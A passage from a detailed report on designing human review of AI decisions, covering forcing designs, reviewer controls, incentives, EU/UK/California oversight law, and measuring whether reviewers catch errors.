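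Forcing also seemed to help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When they counted both choices, the ingredient and its replacement, only people with a high need for cognition did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong. Those people also disliked the forcing designs more. The researchers suggest saving the most effective designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. One reason to limit them is time, since the waits alone added up to six and a half minutes over a block of 13 meals, in a study that took people 15 minutes on average.

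### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in November 2026, found no benefit from judging first. In the trial, 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its accuracy at 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last.

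Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's answer. They could replay the recording and change their own answer.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, so judging first may not have done any harm. The 95% interval for its effect in the last block runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better, so any benefit there is probably small.

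The first answers of people who judged first didn't become less accurate over the four blocks, and in the last three they were more accurate than their final answers. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer there replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This group's confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

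In the last block, the AI gave wrong answers, and the researchers also took the sound and the on-screen image from different recordings as an extra warning sign. They can't tell how much each fault contributed to the result in that block.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure besides the heart-sound result. In an experiment with 373 participants, three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The skin-condition experiments, however, support having reviewers judge first, since people deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first. According to Columbia DBMI, the researchers hadn't expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians.

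### What might reconcile the results

Judging first may work mainly when the reviewer can then find out who is right. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so someone who had already noticed a heap of rice could see from the list that the AI had missed it. In the heart-sound trial, the AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who disagreed could replay the recording, but had no reasoning or evidence from the AI to check.

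The reviewer also has to be able to do the task unaided, or a first judgment is just a guess. People without AI found the carbohydrates in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, so forcing had some ability to protect. The doctors had ability too, but perhaps not enough confidence in it. Almost half had no professional experience, and on average they rated their skill with a stethoscope at 3 out of 5. A doctor who doubts their own skill might sensibly defer to a machine with a reported accuracy of 96%.

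Time pressure can reverse the effect of working alone first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with a language model available from the start, only later, or not at all. Those who had it from the start wrote better essays when time was short, but tended to do worse than people who had begun alone when there was enough time. Time pressure can't explain the heart-sound result, since the doctors could replay each recording as often as they liked. But the essay study does give a reason not to hide the AI's answer from an emergency clinician who has two minutes to decide.

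How the AI fails may also matter. The AI in the meal experiment made mistakes throughout, whereas the one in the heart-sound trial was right nine times out of ten before it declined. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, direct answers, or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that people who got direct answers came to rely on the system more over time and, when it later gave wrong guidance, were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The finding fits the heart-sound trial, where an accurate first block may have led the doctors to trust the AI's later advice. Schlicker and colleagues always presented the blocks in the same order, so their trial can't test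 this.

### Waiting is not the same as thinking

A delay gives the reviewer time to think, but she may not use it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of waiting from that of thinking in an experiment with 398 people who wrote short essays about the four-day working week. In one version, a chatbot coached writers from the start but wouldn't write text for them until their draft contained a position and a supporting claim. In another, the chatbot's text-writing feature unlocked after the same number of minutes as it had for a matched writer in the first version, regardless of what the person had written.

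Of the 60 people whose feature unlocked on the timer, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting claim, and 16 had written nothing.

Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-written passages, half of which contained errors, without help. People who had unlocked the feature through their own work finished this task faster than those on the timer, and were about as accurate at telling sound passages from flawed ones. Requiring work first therefore moved effort to an earlier stage without significantly changing the total time across both tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited the timer group separately, and a software fault stopped the feature from unlocking for 14 people in that group.

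Showing the answer on request has a similar weakness, because people may just click every time. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week study of chess students who all received automatic AI tips at key moments. Those who could also ask for help whenever they wanted improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others. The students who could ask for help knew they were relying on the AI too much, but used it more and more. The study measured learning, not error detection, but it makes it seem less likely that the good result for Buçinca and colleagues' button, found in a 15-minute session, would last.

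### Questions, reasons and counter-arguments

The wording of a question can matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which had an error in the plan. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

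People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than those who answered the "what if" question, although people found "what if" more helpful. Neither question was significantly better than the "Proceed" button, and asking both didn't help further. The advantage of the assumptions question is doubtful because a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no question. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent, so one of them may contain a labelling error.

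Still, a question about assumptions suits an agent's plan. In the invoice case, asking "What does this plan assume the auditor is allowed to see?" would lead the user to recheck her own instruction to share only totals.

There is less evidence on requiring reviewers to write reasons. The closest test cited here is the essay experiment, where writers had to support a position before the chatbot would write for them. A reason that the reviewer writes after seeing the AI's answer may only repeat it, and with a drop-down list she may choose whatever closes the window, as doctors may do with drug alerts. It would be better for her to give one fact from the file, with a link to the document, before seeing the AI's answer.

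Counter-arguments show reviewers the case against the machine's recommendation, which the other methods leave out. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that cognitive forcing designs explain only the recommendation and don't help reviewers assess the other options. An officer who waits 30 seconds to read why a claim looks fraudulent still hasn't seen any evidence that it is honest.

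Organisations have long asked staff to play devil's advocate, but people often argue weakly for views they don't hold, and their colleagues can come to dislike them for playing the role. Giving the role to an AI avoids that dislike. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under the right conditions. But in the DeepMind fact-checking study, showing two opposing arguments side by side made no clear difference. Counter-arguments, like explanations, are more useful when they consist of facts the reviewer can check.

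### What to do with a disagreement

Judging first leaves a record of what the reviewer thought alone, which is useful even if she then defers to the AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a three-stage design in which people answer, see the AI's advice and answer again. Researchers then compare the two answers to measure how far the advice moved them.

An organisation could use the same record to detect a failing AI. Suppose that reviewers working alone are right on a share u of yes-or-no cases, that the AI is right on a share q, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on a share

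u × (1 − q) + (1 − u) × q

of cases. If u is 75%, disagreement is 30% when the AI is right 90% of the time, 50% when it is right half the time, and 75% when it is always wrong. A doctor who disagrees with the AI more often than last month can't tell which of them has got worse. A hospital that sees disagreement rise for all its doctors at once has good reason to suspect the AI, and about a hundred cases before and after the change would usually be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50%.

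Disagreement between a person and an AI can also be used to decide which cases need a second person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. In simulations using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

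The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. These people tended to keep their own answers, unlike the doctors in the heart-sound trial, who deferred to the AI. This is another sign that the effect of advice varies a great deal with the task.

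Overall, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the procedure was more accurate on average. But if letting an AI error through does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI, advice is the better choice. The procedure also did worse than explained advice at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time. At that level both people are guessing, so a second opinion adds little.

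### How an added step becomes routine

Extra steps lose their effect if reviewers learn the quickest way through them. An officer who must judge first can click "approve" on every claim and change her answer once she sees the AI's. If she must write a reason, she can paste in "documents checked", and if she must wait, she can answer an email. When nearly every claim should be approved, these shortcuts seldom change the result.

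Spatola argues that short deadlines and productivity targets also turn reviewers' scrutiny into routine acceptance, especially when the drawbacks of questioning the system seem to outweigh the benefits. If a manager requires a written reason without lowering the daily quota, reviewers will probably paste one in.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier findings that people skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much a burden. The forcing experiments with meals, plans and heart sounds each took a single session, so they can't show how reviewers behave after months of use. An organisation can check its own records for signs that reviewers have stopped forming their own judgment, such as first answers that take two seconds or the same sentence under every decision.

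### When the extra step is worth its cost

The earlier inequality for deciding whether to review a case also works for an added step, if each term stands for the change that the step makes:

p × Δh × L > (1 − p) × Δf × F + Δc.

Here p is the base rate of bad cases, Δh is the increase in the share of bad cases the reviewer catches, Δf is the increase in the share of good cases she wrongly refuses, and Δc is the cost of the added time. L is the loss from a miss, and F is the loss from a false alarm.

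The meal experiment gives rough values of 0.19 for Δh and 0.05 for Δf. In the running example, about 8% of the detector's 108 flags are real, and adding the step to those flags is worthwhile if L exceeds about 2.9F + 63Δc. Adding it to all 1,000 of the agent's daily actions, of which 1% are harmful, is worthwhile only if L exceeds about 26F + 526Δc. If the step takes a minute, the Δc term alone is about an hour of work in the first case and almost nine hours in the second. The heart-sound trial's results would make Δh zero or negative, so the step would never be worthwhile. A designer therefore needs to measure Δh on the actual task before requiring every reviewer to do the step.

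Stopping a family's benefits is serious enough to justify the full sequence of steps below, which combines the methods above. No experiment has tested the combination.

1. The officer reads the claim and its documents without seeing the AI's score or recommendation.
2. She records a decision and her confidence in it, and links the fact that mattered most.
3. The AI's recommendation appears, with links to its evidence.
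4. If she still intends to stop the payments, the screen shows the strongest fact in the claimant's favour, even if the AI agrees with her. People and AI systems can make the same mistake.
5. If she and the AI disagree after she has checked the evidence, a second officer decides from the file without seeing either answer.
6. The system keeps her first and final answers, so that the organisation can track disagreement.

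Suppose the first three steps take ten minutes, and 30% of claims need four more minutes of checking. If half of those go to a second officer for eight minutes, the average is 12.4 minutes per claim. If an office can't spare that much time, officers will probably rush the first judgment, so it would be better to use the full sequence on fewer claims.

A reviewer checking a £40 travel expense usually doesn't need to judge it before seeing the AI's recommendation. The screen shows the recommendation beside the receipt immediately, and she can approve the claim with one click. A question appears only when a specific detail is inconsistent, for example "The hotel bill is dated two days after the trip. Who approved the extra nights?" On a random 2% of claims, the screen hides the recommendation until she has recorded her own decision, which gives the organisation some independent judgments to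 compare with the AI's. If an ordinary claim takes 15 seconds, a question adds a minute to one claim in twenty, and judging first adds two minutes to one in fifty, the average is about 20 seconds per claim.

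## Giving reviewers the means and authority to change the outcome

A reviewer can judge a case correctly and still be unable to change the outcome. The screen may have no control that fixes the problem, or a manager may forbid her to use an existing control, as some managers did at the Polish job centres.

A reviewer may also see the AI's output too late to change the outcome. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The students had already received the assistant's answers, so the tutors' comments could at best improve later conversations. Nobody could have read all 2,493 interactions as they happened, and the researchers expect delayed review to become more common as AI systems do more.

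### Controls beyond approve and reject

In the invoice case, approving leaks the raw rows and rejecting leaves the auditor without the totals, so the user needs a way to tell the agent to rebuild the file. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", a reviewer who thinks a case is nearly right has to guess which button does less damage, and nobody can tell from her click what was wrong.

One of the tutors complained about having only two choices and wanted finer ones. Another got around the limit by referring some decisions to teaching assistants. But a third wanted to give most answers a quick thumbs up or down and write comments only where needed. A screen can serve all three by keeping the common choices to one click and putting the other controls nearby.

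The table covers seven controls. The defaults in the last column are suggestions based on reasoning, not on experiments.

| Control | What the screen must show | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reject | Whether this cancels one action or the whole job, and what the AI will do next | The action doesn't happen, and the person waiting for it gets a notice |
| Edit | The old and new versions, and anything else the change affects | The draft stays unsent |
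| Ask for more | Who has to reply, by when, and whether the case is on hold | A reminder goes out, then a colleague takes over |
| Pause | What has stopped, what is still running, and any half-finished work | The system stays paused and alerts a named person |
| Undo | What the system can restore, what it can't, and the deadline | The change becomes permanent at the deadline |
| Escalate | Who has the case, whether they have opened it, and what they can decide | The case goes to a named deputy |
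| Stop the system | Which processes will stop, who can restart them, and who will handle waiting cases | The system stays off and staff handle urgent cases by hand |

Editing can hide the AI's mistakes from the people who maintain it. If a radiologist corrects an AI-drafted report and the system stores only the final text, nobody can count how often the drafts were wrong. The system should keep both versions. After anyone edits an agent's proposed action, the reviewer also needs to approve the exact new version.

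Escalation works only if someone has time to handle the escalated cases. Suppose ten reviewers each review 100 cases a day and escalate 5% of them. At ten minutes each, the 50 escalated cases take 8.3 hours, which is a full-time job. If the organisation hasn't given anyone that job, the escalate button is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

Stopping an AI system halfway through a task can itself cause harm. An agent that halts after moving 23 of 40 invoices leaves them split between two folders. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, *Article 14*, asks for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For this agent, a safe state could mean finishing the current move, starting no others, and listing the 17 invoices that remain. If the agent were leaking data, it would be safer to cut its network connection immediately.

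### Choosing what happens by default

When a request times out, the system has to do something. Let p be the share of waiting actions that are harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful one through, and D the loss from delaying a harmless one. If holding an action prevents its harm, holding is the better default when

p × L > (1 − p) × D.

In the running example, the detector flags 108 actions a day, of which nine are harmful and 99 are harmless. When a flag goes unanswered, holding the action is therefore better than letting it through if a harmful action does more than 11 times as much damage as delaying a harmless one. Leaking a customer database is easily that damaging, but putting a meeting in the wrong calendar might not be.

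"Hold" can also mean different things. If an AI recommends stopping a family's benefits and no officer responds, the system could freeze the payments or continue them. Freezing them would carry out the recommendation without a review, so the payments should continue until an officer decides. A possible bleed on a head scan can't wait in a queue, so an unanswered alert should go to another clinician within minutes.

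The screen should state the default and the deadline, for example "If you don't answer by 15:00, the agent will not send this file." Otherwise, if the default is to approve, a reviewer who leaves a case open while she checks it may not know that she is letting it through.

### Time, expertise and permission to disagree

A quota can penalise disagreement with the AI even if the manager never mentions it. Suppose an officer takes five minutes to approve a claim when the AI recommends approval, and 25 minutes to overrule the AI, because she has to gather documents and write reasons. In an eight-hour day she could approve 96 claims. If she overrules the AI on one in ten, she will finish about 69. A dashboard that counts completed claims would make her look 29% less productive than a colleague who approves everything. The organisation could give extra credit for the time that overruling takes,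 or remove the count from performance reviews.

Override rules can create a similar imbalance. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation that the screening tool had marked as mandatory, but not to open one. They still declined about a third of these investigations. The requirement may have discouraged them from declining more, but nobody tested the tool without it.

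Reviewers also need the right expertise. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A benefits officer may recognise an impossible income but miss a fault that affects every claim from one region. Someone who maintains the AI might find that fault but know nothing about benefit law. Reviewers should therefore be able to escalate cases to a technical specialist as well as a senior officer.

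### Paying people to check an AI that is nearly always right

A reviewer gains less from checking an AI as the AI gets better. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer £1 worth of effort and catches 90% of the AI's errors. Her employer pays her a bonus R for every case that turns out right. If she approves everything unread, she still gets the bonus whenever the AI is right. Checking earns her more only when the AI is wrong, so it is worth her while if

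p × 0.9 × R > £1,

where p is the share of cases the AI gets wrong.

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus per correct case that makes checking worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | £11 |
| 1% | £111 |
| 0.1% | £1,111 |

The employer has to pay this bonus on almost every case, because almost every case is right. At an error rate of 1%, it would spend about £111 per case to get £1 worth of effort.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. Any more complicated rule based only on accuracy, such as a bonus for reaching a certain overall accuracy, also requires pay to grow without limit as errors disappear. However, the lower bound they proved for these rules grows only with the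 logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only doubles.

Their solution is to plant errors and pay for correcting them. If the employer makes the AI wrong on purpose in a share ρ of cases and pays a bonus b for each planted error that the reviewer fixes, checking is worthwhile in the same example when

ρ × 0.9 × b > £1.

If 2% of cases contain errors, b has to be about £56. The employer pays it on only 1.8% of cases, so the average cost stays at about £1 per case however accurate the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's natural ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected.

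This scheme could fail on a screen with only "approve" and "reject", because a reviewer could collect every bonus by rejecting every case. In Yin and colleagues' model, the reviewer has to submit the correct answer. A designer could likewise require her to identify the error, and could deduct money for wrong rejections.

These results describe people who care only about pay and effort, and whose employer can't fine them. Many doctors would check a scan carefully without a bonus. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, which fits the experiments on rare errors. But the model doesn't show how much those norms help. Authority may also motivate people. In the economic model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an organisation that wants a person to make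 an effort is more likely to let that person decide.

Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that an AI with predictable weaknesses can be easier to oversee than one whose errors are spread evenly. If a claims system fails mainly on self-employed people, an officer can concentrate on their claims, where each check is more likely to find an error.

### What reviewers asked for and what a new screen changed

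People also put effort into a task for reasons other than pay. In 2025, Faas and colleagues held four co-design workshops, where a screen's intended users help design it. Experts in psychology and computer science first checked an AI's marking of student answers, the exercise described earlier, then discussed what they needed and built paper models of a better screen.

Workshop participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, make a meaningful contribution, and exchange views with colleagues and the AI. They preferred to look for points the AI had wrongly awarded or settle borderline marks rather than check every answer. Some liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. That may keep a reviewer motivated, but the AI's errors won't necessarily be in those tests. The workshops didn't test whether the designs helped people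 catch more errors.

The tutor study tried some of these ideas in a real statistics course with 159 students. Each of the eight tutors had to comment on at least five AI conversations a week for three months. After six weeks they described the work as boring and tedious, and most said they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

In week 9 the researchers introduced a new screen. Tutors could now:

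- filter conversations, for example by length;
- save a conversation for later;
- share one with other tutors;
- send a message to the student;
- receive comments on their own feedback.

The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the AI's instructions, mainly so the AI would explain less of the context and give away less in its hints.

Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter, which let them choose the conversations they found most interesting. Sharing gave them a sense of community. On the questionnaire, however, all but one rated the work as equally or less connected to other people than before. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing made the tutors notice how isolated the task still was. Ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their task and its effects, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one.

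All eight tutors still had doubts about their impact. Their comments had changed the AI only once, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. One tutor noticed the change, but another said that the comments didn't continuously lead to "actual improvements in the responses of ALA", the learning assistant. The message button let tutors intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply, so tutors couldn't easily tell whether a message had helped.

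The tutors also disagreed about what the AI should do. One saw a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another, and several asked for a shared standard. The researchers argue that a screen can display a standard and show tutors where they disagree, but that the teaching team or the provider has to choose the standard. Without one, each tutor decides what the AI should do in whichever conversations he or she opens.

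The study can't measure the effect of any single feature because it had only eight people, lasted about three weeks on the new screen, and introduced all the changes together. It also didn't measure whether tutors caught more errors. Its best evidence is about the missing link between comments and results, which tutors raised both before and after the redesign.

### Showing reviewers what their action led to

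The tutors needed to know whether anyone had read a comment, whether the AI had changed because of it, and whether students had benefited. They couldn't have learned this from a message such as "Thank you for your feedback". A screen could mark each comment as received, under review, adopted, or declined with a reason. The lecturer would keep control over changes, and tutors could see what happened to their comments.

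The screen can report the outcome of decisions on individual cases. An officer's monthly page might read: "You overruled the AI on 14 claims. A second officer agreed with 12. Five of the 14 involved missing payslips, and on 3 April the developers corrected how the AI reads them." The officer learns how good her judgment was and what it changed. Feedback may also help her catch errors, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment.

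The organisation has to look for wrong refusals as well as misses, because reviewers who hear only about their misses will learn to refuse more. A second person could recheck a small random sample of approvals and refusals, so that the monthly page covers both kinds of mistake.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to enable reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. To keep the two checks separate, the screen should hide the first person's answer from the second.

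The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A reviewer who sees the same fault in ten cases therefore needs a way to report the pattern to someone who can suspend the system.

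Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and access to benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

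In California, by contrast, human involvement can exempt a business from the rules. The state's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the duties apply to significant decisions, according to the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, the state privacy agency's response to public comments. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

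Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that decisions that meet these conditions fall outside the rules. A business can therefore add a reviewer to avoid duties such as notifying people, which gives it a reason to overstate what the reviewer does. The National Law Review expects review to fall on relatively senior staff, because they have the authority to change decisions. They may also have the least time for each case.

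In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if no human has meaningful involvement in taking it. The same test has applied to police and other law-enforcement bodies since 5 February 2026, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act. Organisations may still make significant decisions automatically, but with restrictions, and they must provide safeguards.

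According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer has suitable training, considers the relevant data, and has the discretion and authority to alter the decision before it takes effect. Organisations should also record how the person was involved. A manager who reviews attendance data and then decides whether to warn an employee is meaningfully involved, but there is no meaningful involvement when a bank sets credit limits automatically and looks at a case only if the customer complains.

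The ICO also considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. A design that sends reviewers only the doubtful cases may catch more errors than a hurried look at every case, but under the draft guidance the decisions that skip review would count as solely automated. A decision that took effect because a request timed out would too.

| Rules | What they imply for the screen | What they leave undefined |
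| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Controls to override, reverse and stop, with help in interpreting the output | Time per case, an acceptable rate of missed errors, and what happens if nobody answers |
| California | The output beside other relevant information, and a control that changes the decision | How thorough the analysis must be, and how to show that authority is real |
| UK | The data behind the decision, a review step before it takes effect, and a record of the review | How much checking turns a routine approval into meaningful involvement |

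The UK details may change. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the regulator expected to publish final guidance later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### Whether oversight rules protect people or shift the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors reliably, which the evidence suggests people can't do. He argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, even if she had no realistic chance of preventing the harm.

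Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the rules need not leave reviewers powerless, since the AI Act requires organisations to give them authority and support. Under the Act, oversight is also meant to protect against risks that remain after the other requirements are met, so a provider can't use a reviewer to excuse a badly built system. Faas and colleagues, writing about the tutors, describe oversight as one of the few ways to fulfil a duty of care to students once an AI stands between them and their teachers. In Allegheny County, workers with access to the records corrected many of the tool's errors.

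This reply is convincing where reviewers have that authority and support, but the rules don't require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors. Under Article 14, reviewers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, yet a reminder to verify made no measurable difference in Skitka's experiments. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with the defenders' case, since a reviewer with real authority and enough time should be able to pass a test.

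The design of the records also affects who is blamed. A log that reads "Approved by J. Smith, 14:02" identifies only Smith. If the log also shows that she had 90 seconds, 140 cases waiting and no access to the claimant's documents, an investigator can see that the people who set up the review share responsibility for a mistake.

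## Testing whether review catches errors

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an organisation needs some cases whose right answer it already knows. It can easily measure how often reviewers approve, how often they override the AI, how long they take and how confident they feel, but these figures don't depend on the right answer, so each can look the same whether the review is good or bad.

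The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer refuses what the AI proposed. In the running example, a detector sends the reviewer 108 of an agent's actions a day, nine of them harmful. The three reviewers below each refuse nine of the 108, so they all have an override rate of 8.3%.

| How the reviewer decides | Harmful actions refused, of 9 | Harmless actions refused, of 99 | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
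| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the evidence | 8 | 1 | 11% | 99% |
| Refuses at random | 0.75 on average | 8.25 on average | 92% | 92% |
| Refuses unfamiliar file names, which happen to be harmless | 0 | 9 | 100% | 91% |

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 8% to 4%, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewer may be missing half of the mistakes they used to catch. When the only choices are "approve" and "refuse", the approval rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same problem, as with the 93% approval rate among Claude Code users.

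The share of outputs that get reviewed is a weak measure of whether review catches errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed code changes in open-source projects from 224 organisations. Among changes with no detectable AI use, about 80% were reviewed by another person, roughly the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines. Regular contributors were also submitting far more code, so reviewers may have been reading less carefully, or more of the code may have needed no comment.

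Review time is a better clue, but only between similar cases. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognised a hidden defect as on those where they missed it. But they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a timetable task whose defect only one person in 12 fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine in 12 succeeded. A manager who compared those averages would wrongly conclude that the timetable task was better reviewed.

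### Feeling careful, acting carefully and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into three kinds. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a planted defect. Each of the 36 participants had six tasks. In two, the AI agent's code was correct; in two, it had a defect that passed the automatic checks; and in two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

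| Kind of oversight | How the researchers measured it | Result on the tasks with silent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 misses (79%) |
| Behavioural | Reading code, running tests, questioning the agent | Some check beyond the mandatory one in 65 of 71 tasks (92%) |
| Effective | Whether the person fixed the defect | 28 of 71 defects fixed (39%) |

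An organisation that measured only the first two would have concluded that its reviewers were doing well. Confidence was nearly useless as a warning, since in the first half of the session it averaged 4.30 for defects people fixed and 4.12 for those they didn't.

Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly were no more thorough than others. A rating that is unusually low for a particular reviewer might therefore be a reason to recheck that case, but the ratings give no basis for ranking reviewers.

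Monitoring software could also mislead. The amount of typing and mouse movement didn't distinguish successes from failures. When people fixed a silent defect, they had spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they failed. A program that treated typing as a sign of effort would have penalised them. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably identify successful checks.

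People's checks failed at different stages. Many were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, people produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. After the feedback halfway through, people checked no more often than before, but they recognised more of the defects. A tester should record where each review failed, because a screen that suggests relevant tests won't help someone who misreads the result.

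Programmers with more Python skill also fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Designers who test a screen on expert colleagues could therefore overestimate how well it works for novices. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

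Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 9% comes from only six people, and even if the 11 tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from under 1% to 41%. Overall, people did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure. That comparison is less clear because everyone repeated the sequence and so had already seen a visible failure by the second half.

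If the effect is real, it complicates testing, because many testing systems tell reviewers immediately when they miss a planted case. A second planted case soon afterwards would then measure their alertness after a warning, which may be much higher than usual.

### How to run a test

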